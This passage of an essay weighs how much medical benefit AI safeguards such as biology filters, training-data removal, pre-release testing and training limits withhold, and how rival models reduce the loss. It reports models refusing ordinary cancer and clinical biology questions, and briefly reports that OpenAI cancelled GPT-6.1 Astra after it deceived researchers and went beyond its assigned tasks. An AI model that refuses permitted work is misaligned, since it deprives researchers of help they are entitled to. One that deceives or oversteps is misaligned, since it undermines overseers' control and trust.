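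Golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply vitamin A, is a weaker case. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that delay in approving it had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over a decade. They combined estimates of the harm from vitamin A deficiency with assumptions about how many people would eat the rice and how much it would help them. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover objected that the rice wasn't ready, because the new varieties had yielded less than ordinary ones in field trials. If they are right, regulators and campaigners delayed much less of the benefit than critics claim for much of that decade. The Philippines approved the rice for farming in 2021, but a court withdrew the permit in 2024.

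Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's decision to phase out its working nuclear reactors was causing about 1,100 deaths a year. They predicted which power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open, then converted the extra pollution, mostly from coal, into deaths. A version published in 2022 lowered their estimate of the total yearly cost from about $12 billion to €3–8 billion, so the figure depends a good deal on that prediction and on the assumed effect of pollution on health. Although Strauss's promise failed, the reactors that were built saved many lives by replacing coal.

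### Where AI systems fit

The losses from drug review, late vaccination and reactor closures could be measured because the products existed and people could observe or test their effects somewhere. British patients were taking drugs that Americans couldn't get, and trials had shown what several of them did. When Strauss predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", no power station sold it at anywhere near that price, and in 1971 nobody had the cures that the cancer campaign promised. Watson existed, so having a product isn't enough to make the losses measurable. Golden rice also existed, but no variety was ready for farmers and nobody had measured how many deaths it would prevent.

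The table applies these two tests to AI.

| System | Does it exist? | Is its effect on patients known? | Can anyone measure the cost of a delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening software | Yes | Yes for detecting cancer, less so for deaths | Fairly well |
| Sepsis alerts | Yes | Partly, from a study without randomization | Roughly |
| Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill | Yes | Yes, from large trials | Yes, mostly in relief from illness |
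| General chatbots used for medical advice | Yes | Mostly not | Not yet |
| A finished model held back for testing | Yes | No | Only after limited use |
| A future AI that cures most diseases | No | No | No |

Most current medical AI that passes both tests is specialized software, which safeguards on frontier models would hardly affect. General chatbots are closer to Watson. They may help many patients, but good answers to medical questions are no better evidence of that than Watson's agreement with doctors in Bangalore. Researchers could get better evidence by randomly giving some clinics access to a chatbot and comparing patient outcomes. If a company releases a model in one country before another, researchers could also compare the two countries, as Wardell did with Britain and the United States.

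The transformative benefits in Amodei's forecast are as unproven as the promises of 1954 and 1971 were when they were made. Some promises of this kind eventually came true, and these may too. But any figure for the lives lost per year of delay rests on a guess about p that can't be checked against a trial or another country's experience. Peltzman and Gieringer had far better data, and critics still argued that their estimates contained large errors.

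The drug lag also differs from a delay to AI in who bears the risk. When AIDS activists demanded faster approval in 1988, they argued that dying people would willingly accept a more dangerous drug. The FDA had already made such a trade in 1987, when it approved AZT, a highly toxic AIDS drug, in record time. Gieringer wanted to give all patients this choice by letting them take unapproved drugs with a warning. That works when the risk falls mainly on the person who takes the drug, but a patient who accepted the risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for faster cures would be accepting it for everyone else too.

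An uncertain benefit can become a proven one, as gene therapy's has. A regulator who delayed a gene therapy for babies with a muscle-wasting disease today could count the resulting deaths, which was impossible in 1999 because nobody knew which virus would work or when. If AI starts to produce cures that pass their trials, it will become much easier to estimate the harm from delaying the systems that find them, first from the drugs already found and later from the rate at which new ones follow.

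## Whether safeguards block the capabilities that produce the benefits

Most AI safeguards affect patients much less directly than a regulator's decision to hold back a gene therapy, which withholds the treatment itself. A filter on dangerous answers affects certain kinds of question, while a limit on training affects everything a future model might have done. The share of a benefit that a safeguard holds back, s, can therefore range from close to zero to close to one, depending on the safeguard.

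When people already have a tool, s is the share of useful requests that the safeguard blocks, multiplied by the fraction of usefulness they lose by switching to the next best tool. If a filter blocks a third of a drug researcher's useful requests, and the next best model is two thirds as useful, then s is a third of a third, or about 11%.

### Filters on dangerous answers

Anthropic has published detailed figures on its constitutional classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations with the main model and block content that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may discuss. The first version, from 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous answers) from 86% to 4.4%, according to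 Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It also needed 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals of harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that this rise was not statistically significant, because it came to only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

The latest version uses much less computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple probe that reads the main model's internal activity in every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The researchers tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025, in a "shadow" deployment, which records what the classifiers would have blocked without changing any answers. The classifiers would have refused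 0.05% of queries, and they add about 1% to the computation required. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals since the first version, but the researchers also list a rate of 0.073% for the older design, which would make the improvement about a third.

An extra 1% of computing power is too little to delay any benefit. The 0.05% refusal rate is harder to interpret because most queries have nothing to do with biology. If one query in 200 came from a life scientist and all the refusals fell on those queries, the filter would refuse 10% of scientists' questions. The overall rate doesn't show whether refusals are concentrated like this, but the researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

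Anthropic uses much broader filters on its strongest models. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon help that they could not find elsewhere. At launch, safeguards of all kinds triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. That could be up to 100 times the rate for Sonnet 4.5, although a session usually contains many queries. When the biology filter triggers, the weaker Opus 5 answers instead, so the user loses only the difference in capability between the two models.

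In August, Anthropic retrained the filter and cut these fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic admits that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It argues that useful and dangerous work can be hard to tell apart, and gives the example of the blood pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. This difficulty explains why a filter has to be broad, but a broad filter also blocks the work most likely to produce new drugs.

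The best measurement of a filter's effect on capability comes from programming. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, is the same model as Mythos 5.1, except that Mythos has looser filters for approved users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks. The filters therefore lowered the score by about 8%, even though an older model took over the cybersecurity tasks they blocked. The gap would probably be larger for drug research, because the biology filter covers nearly all of that work.

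Anthropic has also loosened its cybersecurity filters, which now interrupt programmers about 60% less often. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for weaknesses in software but not to write code that exploits them, and it hands penetration testing (authorised attacks that check a system's defenses) over to weaker models. These limits could delay some protection against attacks like the one on Change Healthcare, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

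### Complaints and trusted access

Derya Unutmaz, a physician and researcher, complained in July that Fable 5 would not answer a question about the top ten unsolved problems in cancer research. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected this and similar complaints from social media. The complaints show that the filter made absurd mistakes, but not how often.

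*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post by a researcher who blogs at bede.im, makes a more careful comparison. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, wrote a question about a method that removes human DNA from patients' samples so that doctors can identify the microbes in them. Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds in September, but the older Opus 5 and several downloadable models answered it. Quick gave two of the downloadable models 85% and Opus 5 75%. This was one question graded by one expert, but it concerns ordinary clinical work, and it shows that a newer model can be less useful to a biologist than the one it replaces. The factor u covers how much is lost when other developers' models can fill the gap.

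An anonymous biologist, in a guest post for Cremieux titled *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, worries less about Fable itself than about what governments might copy from it. The biologist argues that if every new model had to meet the standard Fable met at launch, people couldn't ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. This is a good argument against writing a particular filter into law. Anthropic fixed many of the false alarms within about two months because it could change the rules whenever it liked.

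Companies have responded to such complaints with trusted access, under which they check who a customer is and then loosen the filters. OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, this way in April 2026. Its first customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). To qualify, organizations must be doing legitimate research to improve human health and have strong security. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate route for vetted organizations to use its ordinary models for biology, and its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a plan for laboratories at American universities.

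Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, offers Mythos 5.1 with filters designed for professional research. The program had just enrolled its first participants in late August, when Anthropic wrote in *Expanding support for scientists* that other biologists and chemists would be limited to Opus models for now. In September, only certain American organizations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working to admit more, including some abroad.

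If trusted access worked perfectly, a biology filter would delay almost no medical benefit, because everyone who develops drugs would have passed the check. In practice, trusted access favors large American institutions. A small laboratory in Nigeria working on a neglected tropical disease is much worse placed, even though Amodei forecasts that about half of AI's health benefits will reach the poorest countries. No figures seem to be public on how many applicants the companies turn away or how long approval takes, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is.

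### Removing hazardous training data

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. How this affects the model's skills is easier to measure than the effect of filtering its answers, because researchers can train the same model with and without the material.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained without text related to biological threats. On one kind of question that stands in for dangerous knowledge, the models did no better than chance, and they showed no apparent net loss of skill outside biology. That result is reassuring for most users, but it doesn't cover the ordinary biology that a vaccine researcher needs.

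In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured how filtering training data affects models' biological capabilities. Protein language models learn patterns in protein sequences, much as ordinary language models learn patterns in text. The team, which included researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), some on all the data and others on data without viral proteins. They then compared each model's predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements.

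Larger models made better predictions, but filtered models gained less from the increase in size than unfiltered ones. The gain was about 64% smaller for viral proteins, with a margin of error from 40% to 87%, and about 1% smaller for other proteins. Of the safeguards considered here, this is the closest anyone has come to measuring s directly, although better predictions are still several steps away from a medicine.

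Most of the loss in performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, partly because the unfiltered models were best at these. In one of the tests, the loss was concentrated among viruses that infect people but are not on the team's list of the most dangerous pathogens. The filter may therefore hinder research on ordinary viral diseases more than its purpose would suggest. The team also concluded that a determined person could undo the protection, which makes the safeguard less valuable but does not reduce the burden on those researchers.

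Developers of biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, and ESM3's developers left many viral proteins out of the open version's training data. Vetted virologists would lose much less if they could get a second version trained on all the data.

### Security and testing before release

When a company delays a finished model for testing, people can still use the existing one, so they lose only the new model's improvements during the delay. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5 solved 24.7% of the tasks in Anthropic's runs and Fable 5.1 solved 52.6%. The two models came out less than three months apart, so even a short delay can matter to scientists who rely on the newest model. But solving twice as many test tasks doesn't mean making twice as many discoveries, and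 Anthropic notes that its filters probably lowered both models' scores on its tests.

One safeguard can also replace another. Anthropic says that refining Fable 5's biology filter before release would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It released the model with a crude filter instead, which spared programmers the delay but put the burden on biologists. A regulator who forbade crude filters might therefore cause longer delays for everyone.

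An American export control order on June 12, 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely. Users had Fable back by July 1, so people lost the company's strongest models for almost three weeks. Comparing what research teams achieved before, during and after those weeks could show how much a short delay sets research back, but no such study seems to exist.

Security measures against model theft cost money but don't stop customers from using the model, so they should block very few of its benefits. Monitoring can block some uses, because a company that looks for misuse usually wants to keep records of conversations, and some customers can't allow that. Anthropic is working with customers in health care and other industries on a system that keeps the records on the customer's own computers. If it works, hospitals could use the newest model without giving up confidentiality.

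### Specialised tools and general agents

Limits on the pace or scale of training would affect the largest claimed benefits. Some people argue that these limits would do little harm to medicine, because its successes have come from specialised tools. AlphaFold, for example, has no hacking ability. The drugs with trial results so far also came from specialised software, and the 1,614 FDA-authorized AI medical devices mentioned in Townhall's column on medical AI are tools for particular jobs. Specialised biological models are much smaller than frontier systems, as Maiwald and colleagues note, so a cap on very large training runs would not affect them. On this view, governments could slow the development of general models and speed up that of medical ones.

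Barnett disagrees, and expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general agents that can take over many kinds of work, because medical progress needs factories, suppliers and hospitals as well as discoveries. He argues that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because they depend on industries that did not exist, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He doubts that better medical AI alone could cure cancer or reverse aging. He also thinks general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful, so nobody can remove the danger without making them less useful.

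His argument about infrastructure is strong, and it implies that s is close to one for any benefit that depends on AI transforming the whole economy. It also implies that a quick cure is less likely, since an agent that can write software is still a long way from building a helium industry. He is less convincing when he says that danger and usefulness can't be separated. The experiments with viral proteins show that developers can remove a good deal of one skill and keep nearly all of the others. The ability to work alone for weeks is probably much harder to separate, because a research assistant and an agent that breaks into other companies both need it.

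The division between specialised and general AI is also becoming less clear, because general models now operate specialised tools. OpenAI offers an add-on that connects its models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, including AlphaFold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 freely available protein design programs and asked it to design proteins that attach to 12 targets. Nearly half of the designs worked when two outside organizations tested them. The typical rate is 10–15%, though other researchers' targets may have been harder. Many drugs start with a protein of this kind, but they must then go through the same years of trials as any other drug.

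General models can also analyze data. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*, Mythos Preview, an earlier model, solved 82.6% of the problems that at least one human expert had solved. It also solved about 30% of the problems that no expert had solved, but usually in only one or two of five attempts. Anthropic designed the test, but Genentech and Roche found comparable results with a similar test of their own.

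This evidence strongly suggests that a slowdown of general models would affect medical research, but it doesn't show that the harm would be large, because researchers would keep the models that already exist. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told Reuters that the final test in biology will remain laboratory work for some time, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. His company is only beginning to automate that work. If laboratory work is the bottleneck, researchers could use a pause in training to catch up with the models they have.

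### Moving computing power to users and medicine

After Amodei's September essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that one of the surest paths to safety is to devote most computing power to serving people instead of racing toward AI that improves itself, and Meta has pledged to do so. In a November Townhall column, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposes a 75% share of computing power for users. He wants the White House to make that share an industry-wide commitment, and the outside evaluators who already work inside the laboratories to check it. He also wants the government to aim the Genesis Mission, a federal program for science with AI, at curing cancer before the president's term ends. Developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to the program.

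If developers now spend 40% of their computing power on serving users, raising this to 75% would nearly double the service and cut the share left for other work from 60% to 25%. That would slow the development of new models considerably, though people would get more from existing models in the meantime. The slowdown would fade as companies bought more chips. Once a company had 2.4 times as much computing power in total, 25% of it would equal the original 60%.

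The remaining quarter would also have to cover safety research and testing, unless the rule exempted them. Evaluators would need a clear definition of service, since a company can use its finished models to do research that helps build the next one.

Companies would sell the extra service to whoever paid, so none of it has to go to medicine, and Meta's users mostly want something other than cancer research. Thayer says the bottleneck in biomedical discovery may now be computation instead of ideas, but trials take so long that the president's term is far too short to cure cancer with new drugs. Computing power might achieve more by then if hospitals used it to find patients for trials.

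### How large the held-up share could be

The table gives plausible values of s, not adjusted for what other developers supply. Only the figures for viral data come from direct experimental measurement. The ranges for biology filters are guesses, with the 8% loss in programming as a rough guide to the lower end.

| Safeguard | Benefit | Plausible s | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
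| Any filter on a general model | Specialised tools such as breast screening software | About 0 | Nothing, but the tools don't use the filtered models |
| Biology filter without trusted access | Drug research with the strongest general models | 10–50% | Refusal rates, but not the effect on research |
| Biology filter with trusted access | The same research, at approved institutions | Under 10% | Nothing |
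| Removing viral training data | Antiviral research with protein models | 40–87% of the gain from larger models | One prediction task |
| Removing viral training data | Other research with protein models | About 1% of that gain | The same task |
| Testing before release | What a new model adds to the previous one | Nearly all, for as long as the delay lasts | Length of some delays, but not the loss |
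| Limit on pace or scale of training | Cures that require a stronger general model | Nearly all | Nothing |
| Moving computing power to users | Services from existing models | Below 0 | Nothing |

A high s does not necessarily mean a large loss, because a testing delay may last only weeks and a cure that requires a stronger model may never come. The guess about biology filters would be the easiest to replace with data. Anthropic already has the same model with strict and loose filters, so it could give each version to similar teams of drug researchers for a few months and compare how many of their compounds worked in the laboratory.

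## What is lost when one developer holds back and others do not

A researcher whom Anthropic's biology filter turns away can try another company's model. Hugging Face had to switch models when it investigated the attack of July 2026. Commercial models refused to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers because the records contained real attack code. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026).

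Replaceability is the extent to which others supply a benefit that one developer withholds. In the formula for forgone benefits, it determines u, the share that nobody else supplies. If a perfect replacement is available immediately, u is zero and the public loses nothing from the safeguard, however much money the company loses.

### What a four-month gap costs

Suppose a company finishes a model that would bring users benefits worth $100 million a month more than existing models do. The company holds the model back for a year to make it safer, and a rival releases an equally good one after four months. The public loses four months of benefits, or $400 million. Without the rival it would have lost $1.2 billion, so u, the share of that loss that remains, is one third. If the rival's model brings only 80% of the added benefit, the public also loses $20 million a month for the other eight months,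 and u rises to 47%.

The company's own loss is larger and lasts longer. It gives up $720 million in revenue during the year. If half its customers then stay with the rival, it loses another $30 million a month, or about $1.1 billion over three years. Most of this money goes to the rival, so it isn't a loss to the public, although the rival can charge more while it has no competitor. A company that cites its lost revenue as the cost of a safety measure therefore overstates what the public gave up.

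A rival reduces the benefits lost to a delay only if it releases its own model before the delay ends. If the rival were four months behind and the company held its model back for three months of testing, the public would lose all three months of benefits. During a longer pause, people would wait only four months, until the rival released its model.

### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which people can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. The average gap on the index was 8 points. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain that much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so four months may be an underestimate.

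Other measures suggest a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The LessWrong essay *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, though it notes that poor hosting of open models may have exaggerated the gap on private tests.

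The leading closed developers are much closer to each other. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later, and Meta's Muse Spark in April. All four scored within about 1.5 points of each other on Epoch's index. If any of these companies had held its model back, users could have had a comparable one within about two months.

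Sometimes one company gets further ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on another index, but was nine points behind Anthropic's new Fable 5. Z.ai's founder said his company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027, which would be within seven months of the model's release.

All these gaps were measured while the leader was releasing its models. Followers learn from those models, as ChinaTalk argues Chinese laboratories do, and can train their own models on the output. If the leader held back, followers might need longer than the measured gap to catch up.

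### What users did when a model disappeared

An American order shut down Fable 5 in June, three days after its launch, but left Anthropic's other models available. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned blog post, tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which developers use many companies' models. Total traffic was 29 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in the week of the launch and 32 trillion in each of the next two weeks. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6%, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7%.

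The shift to GLM was smaller than these figures suggest. The post's daily data show that an older GLM model already had nearly 2% of the traffic, so GLM gained about five points. Z.ai also released GLM-5.2 within days of the order, and the new model would probably have won customers anyway. Anthropic's share had been 19.1% in the week before Fable came out, only 1.5 points above where it ended up. Developers kept using AI as much as before, but the traffic data can't show whether the people who needed Fable's extra ability managed without it.

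*Chinese AI startup Z.ai narrows gap with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Chen and Soni, 2026) cites some experts who said the curbs on American models had increased demand for GLM-5.2. One analyst expected "partial routing, not overnight replacement". Large organizations typically take several months to switch models, and some in regulated industries may refuse Chinese models whatever their quality or price. Hospitals probably have similar difficulties, so u is likely to be higher for a hospital than for a programmer who can switch in an afternoon.

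OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before release, so nobody had to switch away from it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Users kept GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement, which nobody outside the company can measure. OpenAI soon released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it says comes close to GPT-6 Astra at about a fifth of the price (Digital Trends, *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*). People who couldn't afford Astra may have gained more from Sol than they would have from the cancelled model. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found that 84% of OpenRouter's traffic went to models below the state of the art, so most users there don't depend on the newest model.

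### Benefits that the market would supply anyway

In 2024 Amodei explained why he and Anthropic talked more about AI's risks than its benefits. He wrote that many of the benefits seemed "inevitable" because powerful market forces drive them, whereas people's actions can greatly change the risks. If he is right, a single company has little basis for claiming that its caution causes many deaths, because its competitors will supply most of what it withholds. It also cannot easily justify refusing a safeguard for patients' sake if its rivals would serve the same patients.

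Even inevitable benefits can come late, and anyone who dies in the meantime misses them. Companies also have little commercial incentive to provide some benefits, such as drugs for diseases that mainly affect poor people. If a company withheld a tool for that work, rivals would have little reason to replace it, and u could be close to one.

### When a temporary restriction has lasting effects

The strongest evidence that a short restriction can do lasting harm comes from the race to sequence the human genome. Celera, a company competing with the public Human Genome Project, restricted the use of the genes it sequenced first. Companies had to pay for the data, and academic researchers could not freely share it. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, within two years.

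In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had restricted with genes that had been public from the start. She found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%, and that the effect persisted after the genes became free to use. Once scientists have learned about one gene, they have good reason to keep working on it rather than start on another. Similarly, a laboratory that drops a project because a model refuses to help may not return to it when a rival's model arrives, so counting only the months between the two can understate the loss.

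Medical research as a whole may have fallen by less than Williams's figure, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes could study others. Her later work with Bhaven Sampat found that gene patents had no measurable effect on follow-up research, so the harm seems to depend on the kind of restriction. Celera was the only source of its genes until the public project caught up, whereas a general AI model usually has close substitutes.

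Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the clearest example of one laboratory leading in a field of medicine. In May 2024 DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to drugs and other molecules, but withheld the code. Four months later, the start-up Chai Discovery released a model of similar accuracy. However, DeepMind had described its method in a scientific paper, which a company holding back a model for safety might not do.

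Among general models, GPT-6 Astra leads in science. It solved 68.1% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Anthropic reported 52.6% for Fable 5.1, though each company ran the test itself. Fable has improved quickly on this test, so a lead of this size might not last long.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey's paper, which first appeared in July 2026, examines whom a company delays when it restricts an AI model that is useful to both attackers and defenders. In the paper's model, the company can control access on its own servers, give selected defenders early access before publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the AI model), publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Anyone without access looks for a substitute, for example by building or stealing one or waiting for a competitor to publish one.

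If a group finds a substitute at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance that it still lacks one after t years is

e^(−λt)

Publishing the model therefore raises the group's chance of having the capability by this amount. In Commey's example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers such as state agencies, who wait 13 months on average, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, who wait 17. Publication raises the chance of having the capability after one year by 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders, so in this case withholding the model delays defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

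Withholding a model can still be worthwhile, because publishing it also helps opportunists, who would misuse it only if it were easy to get. Controlled access works best when opportunists would cause severe harm and sophisticated attackers would take a long time to find a substitute. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, Commey found that publishing with safeguards was best in 44%, early access for defenders in 31%, and controlled access in 18%. Controlled access was best in 38% of the cases where opportunistic misuse was most harmful, but in 2.5% of those where it was least harmful.

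These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey chose the input ranges himself. Controlled access was best in 32% of cases when he widened the ranges and in 8% when he narrowed them. He also assumes that the company keeps to its announced policy, that a substitute either does the whole job or is useless, and that the groups find substitutes independently at constant rates. The last assumption is unrealistic, since publishing a model like GLM-5.2 gives everyone a substitute on the same day. The harm from a catastrophe is also an input, so the model can't determine how bad one would have to be to justify withholding.

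Early access helps only if defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the company publishes the model. With Commey's example inputs, a four-month head start works about half the time. If defenders needed two years on average to deploy and attackers three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start would work 11% of the time.

Commey also warns against relying on a company's own preference about how openly to release a model. A company that earns subscription revenue through controlled access may withhold more than is good for the public. A company that publishes its model to win users may release too much, because other people bear most of the harm from misuse.

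### Rivals can replace the risk too

Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models, including GPT-5.5, had the ability that worried the government. If so, suspending Fable 5 removed almost none of that danger. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, but there is independent evidence that dangerous skills spread quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute, which Commey cites, found in July that open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

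If only one company made the ten-year pause in Barnett's comparison, and a rival delivered the same cures four months after that company would have, the pause would delay the cures by at most four months, during which about 0.25% of people would die. To be worthwhile, it would have to cut extinction risk by only a quarter of a percentage point instead of eight points. But the rival's model would probably bring the same danger four months later, which limits what a lone safeguard can achieve. If rivals replace benefits and risk to the same degree, both shrink by the same proportion, and the rivals don't change whether the safeguard is worthwhile.

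When only one developer holds back, the benefits lost and the harm prevented don't always shrink equally. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will answer, so one company's filter may do little if others have none. A lone safeguard can work much better if the danger comes from how a particular model behaves. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra deceived researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Holding back such a model removes the danger it poses, while better-behaved models can supply most of its benefits. But a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead.

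### When every developer is bound

A rule that binds every developer leaves no substitute model, so patients wait out the full delay and attackers can't turn to a less careful company. The table shows how long people would wait for a comparable model if developers held one back for a year, based on the gaps in 2026.

| Who holds back for a year | Who still supplies a comparable model | How long people wait |
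|---|---|---|
| One leading American company | Other leading American companies | Up to about two months, or longer if it was far ahead |
| All leading American companies | Chinese developers of open-weight models | Four to seven months, or longer if they depend on American models |
| Every developer in the world | Nobody | Twelve months |

Barnett's and Bostrom's estimates of the lives lost to delay apply in full only to the last row, because they assume that nobody else builds the AI in the meantime.

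A company often loses less from a shared rule than from a safeguard it adopts alone, because no rival can take its customers while it waits. It may therefore welcome a rule for the whole industry, such as the limits on pace that Amodei proposes, even though patients would lose more from that rule than from the company's restraint alone. The public can lose much more when a rule covers every developer. Anthropic said that applying the government's standard for Fable 5 to the whole industry would essentially halt all new releases by the leading developers.

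## How US regulatory analysis treats unquantified and speculative effects

When a US agency wants to regulate a whole industry, it usually has to publish an estimate of the rule's costs and benefits, called a regulatory impact analysis. Agencies have written these analyses for more than forty years, often for rules whose main effect nobody could measure. The instructions they follow are the closest thing to an official method for counting forgone AI benefits.

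Under Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, an agency should adopt a rule only if its benefits "justify" its costs. President Reagan's 1981 order had required benefits to outweigh costs, and Clinton's wording leaves more room for effects that have no dollar value. Agencies must also consider alternatives, including not regulating, as the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains. That guidance extends the system to independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. Executive Order 12866 doesn't bind Congress, so Congress could pass an AI law without this analysis.

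The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews agencies' regulatory analyses. Agencies must do the fullest analysis for rules that affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. This threshold is the main test in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026).

### The 2003 text and its brief replacement

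OMB's detailed instructions are in Circular A-4, issued in September 2003. The next year, OMB told agencies that under the circular they should treat qualitative effects more systematically than under earlier guidance, and do formal probability analysis for the largest rules. It also warned that it might send back a rule whose analysis fell short.

The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025) describes a longer text that let agencies give extra weight to effects on poorer people and count some effects on foreigners. The new text also set the default discount rate at 2% a year, compared with 3% and 7% in the 2003 text. A dollar of benefit fifty years from now counts for about 3 cents today at 7% and 37 cents at 2%, so the choice of rate greatly changes the weight given to distant cures and catastrophes.

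The revision changed less for unquantified effects. OMB wanted agencies to list the important ones prominently, and it said more about when they could affect a decision. But Kenkel, an economist who commented on the draft, thought its treatment of effects without a dollar value departed from standard practice. Shapiro, in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, says the revision as a whole generally made the analyses more favorable to regulation.

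Agencies had little time to use the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, which applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14192* (White House, 2025), which directed OMB to bring back the 2003 text. OMB did so in February, and that text is still in force in December 2026. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, considers the 2003 text useful but thinks OMB could have improved it.

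The same order told agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one, and to bring the total cost of new rules for the year well below zero. This limit counts costs but not benefits. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* concludes that it effectively replaces weighing benefits against costs with comparing costs and savings. But agencies still have to analyze benefits, and people still argue about which rules should be exempt. In November, Speck's *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (2026) excerpted an essay in which Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center asked for an exemption for tax rules.

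### What agencies must do under the 2003 text

An agency starts with a baseline, its best assessment of "the way the world would look absent the proposed action".

OMB counts forgone benefits as costs. In its example, the cost of banning a drug, a food additive or a hazardous chemical is the net benefit that people lose, after allowing for "the mitigating effects of potential substitutes". This allowance is the same correction as the factor u, so an agency that ignored rival AI models would be violating OMB's instructions.

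Agencies should put a dollar value on effects where they can. Where they can't, they should describe the effect, give the main reasons they can't quantify it, and use "professional judgment" to decide how much it matters. In OMB's primer, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, evaluating these effects is the eighth of nine steps and comes after the agency has added up the dollar values.

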